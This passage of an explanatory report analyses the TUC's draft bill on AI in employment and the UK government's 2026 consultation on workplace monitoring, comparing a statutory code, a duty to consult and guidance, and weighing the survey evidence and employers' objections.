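The bill leaves the maximum awards as "£xx", for ministers to set after consulting employers and employees. It is also inconsistent about the cap that applies when an employer ignores a recommendation on, say, risk assessments. Section 44 gives the cap as "£xx", but section 20 uses the ceiling for the most serious data protection fines, which is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for a large company. Each side ordinarily pays its own costs in a tribunal, as Allen and Masters note in their outline of the bill, so without the figures an employee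 can't judge whether a claim over a missing register entry would be worth a lawyer's fee.

Regulators would have a smaller role. They could demand to see an employer's WAIRAs and register, and ask a court to order their release. An employer that refused without a reasonable excuse, or falsified the documents, would commit an offence punishable by a fine. But the bill gives regulators no power to penalise an employer for failing to carry out a WAIRA.

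### Trials, small firms and the start date

Section 45 allows "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers can test AI systems under the supervision of the Information Commissioner's Office with parts of the law suspended. The developer and an approved body would agree a plan setting the conditions and time limit. The plan could suspend any provision of the bill, including the ban on emotion recognition. Tests may take place "in real world conditions", which would mean with real employees or applicants. The section does not require anyone to consult them or obtain their consent, which is surprising because the bill otherwise relies heavily on consultation.

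Ministers' power to exempt employers with fewer than ten employees does not cover the rules on discrimination, dismissal, emotion recognition or collective consultation. Ministers could excuse a firm with six employees from writing a WAIRA, but the firm would still have to give elected representatives much the same information in writing.

The bill would take effect two years after Parliament passed it, unless ministers brought parts into force sooner. The delay is meant to give employers time to prepare. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would need much of that time to produce the guidance that the audit defence depends on.

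### A duty without a remedy

One of the bill's main provisions could not work as written, although Linklaters called the bill a "ready-made framework" for future legislation. Section 39 would insert the duty to consult unions about AI into the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* as section 198C, with rules for electing representatives in section 198D. The enforcement clause, also numbered 198D, lets unions and employees complain about a breach of "section 198A or section 198B", but not of section 198C, which contains the duty.

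Sections 198A and 198B already exist and have nothing to do with AI. Section 198A, which dates from 2014, applies when a business is being transferred and the new employer plans at least 20 redundancies. If the current employer agrees, the new one may start consulting the incoming staff before the transfer. Section 198B adjusts the ordinary redundancy rules to fit that situation. Read literally, the TUC's bill would create a duty to consult unions about AI but give them no way to enforce it. A tribunal might treat the reference to these sections as an obvious mistake, but an employer that had refused to consult would have a strong incentive to argue that it was not.

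## The government's and employers' answers, and the TUC's lobbying since 2024

The Conservative government in office when the TUC published the bill opposed a new law on AI at work. It wanted existing regulators to apply the principles of its 2023 white paper, using the powers they already had. There was a reasonable case for this, because equality, data protection, and health and safety law apply to an employer's decisions whether or not the employer uses AI to make them. A legal definition of AI written in 2023 might also have soon been out of date, and Parliament may take years to amend an Act, while regulators can revise guidance in months.

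The TUC wanted rights that workers could enforce. After ministers confirmed their approach in February 2024, TUC general secretary Paul Nowak accused them in a statement that month of "ducking this issue" and said that both businesses and workers needed the certainty of new laws.

Labour MP Mick Whitley, who later joined the TUC's advisory committee, had already introduced a bill in May 2023 that would have made employers consult staff and unions before bringing in AI. It would also have reversed the burden of proof in discrimination claims involving AI, Computer Weekly reported. Whitley's bill never became law, but the TUC's bill includes both ideas.

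### Labour's promise

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised in its *Plan to Make Work Pay* that employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives, with a view to agreement, over proposals to introduce surveillance technologies. In the passage the TUC quotes, Labour offered this "at a minimum" and said it would not override existing collective agreements on surveillance. The promise was much narrower than the bill because it gave individuals no right to an explanation or a human review, but it was wider in one respect because it applied whether or not the technology used AI.

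Ministers left the promise out of the Employment Rights Act 2025, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Workplace surveillance technologies*. In October 2024 they had committed to consulting on it instead. Lord Clement-Jones's probing amendment of June 2025 proposed a risk assessment similar to the bill's, but the Act contains no such duty.

The consultation finally ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. The ministers for employment rights and for AI said in the consultation paper that they wanted the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and argued that giving workers a voice would help. Staff who trust a system are more likely to use it properly, and the people who do a job can often see faults that a buyer or supplier would miss.

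However, the government also described no intervention as "a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem. Ministers could therefore reject all three options, including the one that Labour had previously set as its minimum.

### What the consultation covers

The government defines workplace monitoring technologies as digital tools that employers use to collect, track, analyse or make decisions from information about workers and their activities. The tools need not involve AI. GPS trackers in vans and software that logs keystrokes both qualify. The definition would also cover the absence-management system that mishandled a fit note, even if that system only counted days and so fell outside the bill's definition of AI.

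In other respects the bill covers more than the government's consultation. It covers software that sifts job applications, which seems to fall outside the consultation. Applicants are not yet workers, and the government's examples of automated decisions at work, which range from promotion to redundancy, do not include recruitment. The supermarket system that sets shifts from footfall and the weather would probably fall outside the consultation too, because it does not analyse information about workers.

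The government proposed eight principles that employers should follow under any of the options. They cover purpose, transparency, worker engagement, fairness, proportionality, human oversight, wellbeing and accuracy. Under the proportionality principle, for example, an employer that wants to understand general productivity trends should use anonymised or combined data instead of monitoring each person. The options differ mainly in what would happen to an employer that ignored the principles.

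### The three options

Option A is a statutory code of practice, with more detailed guidance alongside it. Nobody could sue an employer simply for breaking the code. A worker would first have to win an existing type of claim, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. If the tribunal found that the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code, it could increase the compensation by up to 25 per cent. An employee who won £20,000 after a dismissal based on unexplained keystroke logging could receive up to £5,000 more.

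The code would place little burden on careful employers and would give tribunals a standard of good practice. But it would not help a worker who objects to constant monitoring and has no other claim. It would also do little for an employee dismissed in the first few months, who usually cannot claim unfair dismissal. Under the bill, by contrast, an employer's failure to carry out a risk assessment or explain a decision would itself be grounds for a claim.

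Option B is the duty that Labour promised. An employer planning to introduce monitoring technology would have to consult and negotiate in good time with unions or elected representatives, with a view to reaching agreement. The employer could still go ahead without agreement. Tribunals would enforce the duty, perhaps through protective awards, which are payments to employees whose employer failed to consult. This is close to what section 39 of the bill was meant to do, and new legislation could avoid the drafting mistake that leaves section 39 without a remedy.

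The government left most of the design open. In a light version, the employer would provide information, let people comment and record how it had considered their views. A strong version would set minimum periods and require negotiation. The government also asked whether employers should need agreement before proceeding in specified high-risk cases, and whether they should have to suspend a system until they had consulted properly. The TUC's draft bill contains neither requirement.

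Option C is guidance with no legal force. The government could publish it quickly, adapt it to workplaces such as warehouses or call centres, and use the experience to decide whether to legislate later. It would help employers who want to behave well but don't know how. The government acknowledged that it might have little effect on the employers least interested in good practice.

| | A: statutory code | B: duty to consult and negotiate | C: guidance | The TUC's bill |
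|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legal duties | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tools without AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Recruitment software | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Explanation and human review | Good practice | Not included | Good practice | Legal rights for high-risk decisions |
| If the employer fails to comply | Higher award in a successful claim | Tribunal claim | No new remedy | Tribunal claim for most duties |

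If ministers did nothing, employers would keep their existing duties under data protection, equality, employment, and health and safety law. If the government chose only option B, it would not address the bill's individual rights, so a worker whose union had accepted a rating system would gain no new right to find out why it gave her a poor rating.

### The case against a legal duty

The CBI's 2021 reply to the TUC left open whether AI at work needed new law. Most of the arguments employers could make against option B appear in the government's own account of its drawbacks. Large companies have personnel departments and established ways of dealing with unions, but a small firm may have neither. Consultation could take up its managers' time and run up legal fees, even for a cheap tool that affects only a few people. The delay could also discourage firms from adopting useful technology.

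Parliament would find it difficult to define monitoring technology. Employers might have to consult about an ordinary office calendar if the definition were broad, and could avoid consulting by choosing products just outside it if it were narrow.

Employers also have legitimate reasons to monitor staff, such as preventing fraud, and some must do so to comply with other rules. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, say it is difficult to balance these purposes with workers' rights, and ask whether the proposals would bring clarity or add complexity. In one survey reported by the TUC, financial services had the largest share of workers reporting surveillance, at 74 per cent. Some of that monitoring probably exists because regulators expect it, and banks cannot agree in negotiations to stop monitoring that the law requires.

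These are good reasons to limit the duty to significant monitoring and to exempt what the law already requires, but weaker reasons to have no duty at all. An employer planning intrusive monitoring must already carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the purpose of the monitoring, its risks and how the employer will reduce them. Much of the information staff representatives would need should already exist.

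### The TUC's response and its wider campaign

Adam Cantwell-Corn and Isabella Rhodes wrote the TUC's consultation response, dated 28 September 2026. They welcomed the consultation and held the government to the wording of Labour's promise. They say employers introduce monitoring without the consultation and negotiation that fair adoption requires. The TUC argues that this harms workers' rights and dignity, and also makes the technology less effective because employers lose their staff's trust and don't draw on their expertise.

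The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026) calls for "full delivery" of the promise on surveillance. Only option B would achieve this, because neither a code nor guidance would oblige employers to consult anyone.

The Communication Workers Union (CWU), a TUC member, strongly supported option B in its own response. According to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), it considered guidance insufficient and would accept a statutory code only as a supplement. It wanted employers to consult before finalising a purchase, and to hand over their impact assessments and details of any automated decisions. It also asked for workers to have "ownership interests" in data about them, which goes further than the bill's right for unions to obtain data. The CWU acknowledged that monitoring can help with safety, training and fraud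 prevention, but said its members' experience had been overwhelmingly negative.

The idea has support outside the unions. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, has proposed consultation rights modelled on redundancy law, according to HRreview's *Black employees face higher risk of surveillance at work, report shows*. The institute also wants to make surveillance a statutory subject of collective bargaining.

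The TUC still supports its bill. The first safeguard in its "worker first plan" of 2025, which FM Business Daily covered, is to implement the bill, and the TUC asked for the same provisions in its 2026 evidence to MPs. But the bill is now part of a broader programme. Computer Weekly's *TUC calls for government crackdown on business AI shortcuts* describes a paper centred on collective bargaining, in which the TUC also sought changes to company tax and stronger powers for regulators. The General Council's account of its work on AI in 2025–26 covers the surveillance promise, bargaining over technology, public procurement, training and "dynamic" pay, but does not mention the bill.

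Some of this lobbying takes place inside official bodies. The TUC has taken part in the government's Women in Tech Taskforce, a panel on responsible AI adoption in the public sector, and the Mayor of London's AI and Jobs Taskforce. The TUC reports that the government has made "pro-worker AI" a theme of its plans, and it believes that weak adoption of AI has given unions leverage. A government that wants faster adoption has a reason to seek the unions' cooperation, but so far the unions have gained seats on panels and no new right for workers to be consulted.

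In September 2026 the TUC's annual congress unanimously passed a motion calling for a "just transition through worker voice", according to *CWU Tech / UTAW* (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, 2026). The CWU then moved the only motion on AI at the Labour Party conference. By 30 October the government had not indicated which option it preferred, and the CWU warned that business opposition could defeat option B. The government was still considering the matter on 3 December, according to *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026).

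In Wales, unions are also trying to influence how technology is designed. Philippa Collins and Sandy Gould wrote *Worker-centred technology* (2026) for TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm, which published it on 18 November. They ran a one-day workshop at which more than 20 union representatives and officers described technology they used at work and discussed how to improve it. The participants wanted systems that workers could trust and help govern, that preserved workers' skills and that remained under human oversight.

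TUC Cymru recruited the workshop's participants through its own networks, so their responses cannot be used to estimate how common these views are. Unlike the bill, the report offers a way for workers to shape a tool before an employer decides to buy it. Collins and Gould suggest pilot projects involving unions, employers and the Welsh Government. Pilots do not need new employment law, which the Welsh Parliament has no power to make. *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) reported TUC Cymru's complaint that employers often exclude workers from discussions about AI.

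### What the surveys show

The government cites estimates that between 20 and 85 per cent of UK employers monitor their staff digitally, and attributes the range to differences in definitions, sectors and people's awareness of monitoring. Workers can report only the monitoring they know about, and managers may count any security log as monitoring.

The government's evidence that monitoring has recently increased has the same weakness. It compares a 2025 survey of managers, in which one in three organisations actively monitored digital activity, with "1 in 5 employers" in the Information Commissioner's 2023 research. The earlier figure seems to come from workers, because the government also reports what people in that research who "suspected" monitoring believed their employer was doing. Managers would probably have reported more monitoring than workers even if the amount of monitoring had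 not changed.

Two polls for unions, taken within a few months of each other, also gave different figures for workplace monitoring. LabourList's *Surveillance isn't new* (2022) reported that over half of UK workers in a BritainThinks poll for the TUC believed they had experienced some form of monitoring. In an Opinium poll for the union Prospect in November 2021, the figure was one in three.

The evidence on whether workers want consultation is more consistent. Computer Weekly reported that BritainThinks found 82 per cent support for a legal requirement to consult workers before introducing monitoring, up from 75 per cent in 2020. Personnel Today's *Taskforce launched to address punitive use of AI in staff monitoring* reported that the 2020 survey questioned 2,133 workers in England and Wales.

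The TUC's YouGov poll of April 2024 supports the same conclusion. The TUC reports that 69 per cent favoured compulsory consultation and 71 per cent opposed using AI in decisions about performance and bonuses. YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults online and put these questions only to those in work. It weighted the results to represent all UK adults, so the working group may not match the workforce exactly, though this is unlikely to explain majorities of that size. More importantly, respondents were supporting consultation in principle, and the results do not show whether they would accept delays or extra costs for their employer.

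The TUC's main evidence that employers consult badly is Prospect's 2020 survey of 7,500 members. More than 70 per cent had "no confidence" in how their employer engaged them in decisions on technology. This is good evidence of distrust among Prospect's members, but weaker evidence about the wider workforce, since the survey covers one union and people may join a union because they are dissatisfied with how their employer treats them. The question also measured confidence in employers, not how often they had consulted anyone.

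### Would existing law be enough?

The government believes that existing law provides "a strong foundation" but that employers do not always understand it or apply it consistently. If so, guidance and better enforcement might solve much of the problem. The Information Commissioner's findings on recruitment software support this view for automated decisions.

The argument does not work for consultation. The government accepts that current duties to consult apply only in limited circumstances, such as health and safety matters. Employees can also request a formal agreement on information and consultation, but generally 2 per cent of the workforce must make the request. An employer could understand its obligations fully and still introduce routine monitoring without consulting anyone. Ministers will probably have to require consultation if they want it to be normal practice everywhere.

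### Does consultation slow adoption?

The delay from consultation depends on how the employer plans. A month of discussion adds little if it happens while a company spends six months choosing and testing software, but it would be a real obstacle for a small firm that could install a tool in an afternoon. The government asked whether a time limit of one, three or six months would be appropriate, but gave no figure for how much adoption a duty to consult might prevent.

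The evidence that consultation improves adoption is also thin. The government cites Gallup research in which business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. Gallup's engagement measure covers how staff feel about their work in general, and success may make staff more engaged. The research did not test whether consulting staff about software makes it work better, or whether a legal duty to consult would. A comparison of similar employers that did and did not consult before introducing the same system would be much more useful.

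A short consultation duty limited to significant systems seems unlikely to do much harm. It could also save employers from expensive mistakes, for example if a manager learns during a consultation that a productivity measure ignores half of what her staff do. This is plausible, but ministers should not present it as an established economic benefit.

### Can a duty keep up with changing systems?

The law on collective redundancies suits a single event with a clear date. Employers often introduce monitoring gradually, through pilots, updates and new features, so it may be unclear when they have to consult. If every update required consultation, representatives as well as managers would soon be overwhelmed.

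One solution is to make the duty to consult again depend on what the employer does with the system. The government suggested that a significant change might be a new purpose or a new use of the results. A delivery company that began using its location data to discipline drivers would have to consult again, but one that installed a security patch would not. This test would miss an update that made a performance score less accurate without changing its purpose. The bill's yearly consultation could catch that problem, though perhaps months late. Combining the two rules, with an exception for minor changes, would work better than either alone.

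Collective agreements could be even more flexible. Andrew Pakes, then Prospect's research director, argued in Computer Weekly that governments would always lag behind technology, so unions had to protect workers through bargaining. An agreement can involve the union at every stage of a system's use. But many workplaces have no recognised union, and their staff would still depend on the law.

### Should platform workers be covered?

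Platform workers, who find work through taxi and delivery apps, are among the people monitoring affects most. But the government said option B would apply most straightforwardly to employees, and platform workers usually are not employees. They are also scattered and often have no union or elected representatives, so a company would find it hard to consult them. The government added that data protection law already gives them safeguards against solely automated decisions.

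Those safeguards are a poor substitute for consultation because they let a driver contest a decision the app has already made about him but give him no say in how it will allocate jobs or rate drivers. The lack of representatives is a better reason to consult drivers directly than to exclude them, and a platform that can send each driver a job could also send a proposal and collect replies. The bill's duty of direct consultation would already require this for drivers who count as workers.

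A code of practice would not solve the problem either. Workers who are not employees cannot claim unfair dismissal, so they would have fewer claims in which a tribunal could consider the code. The widest coverage the government listed for option B is everyone exposed to monitoring except the self-employed, which would exclude a self-employed courier however closely an app tracked her.
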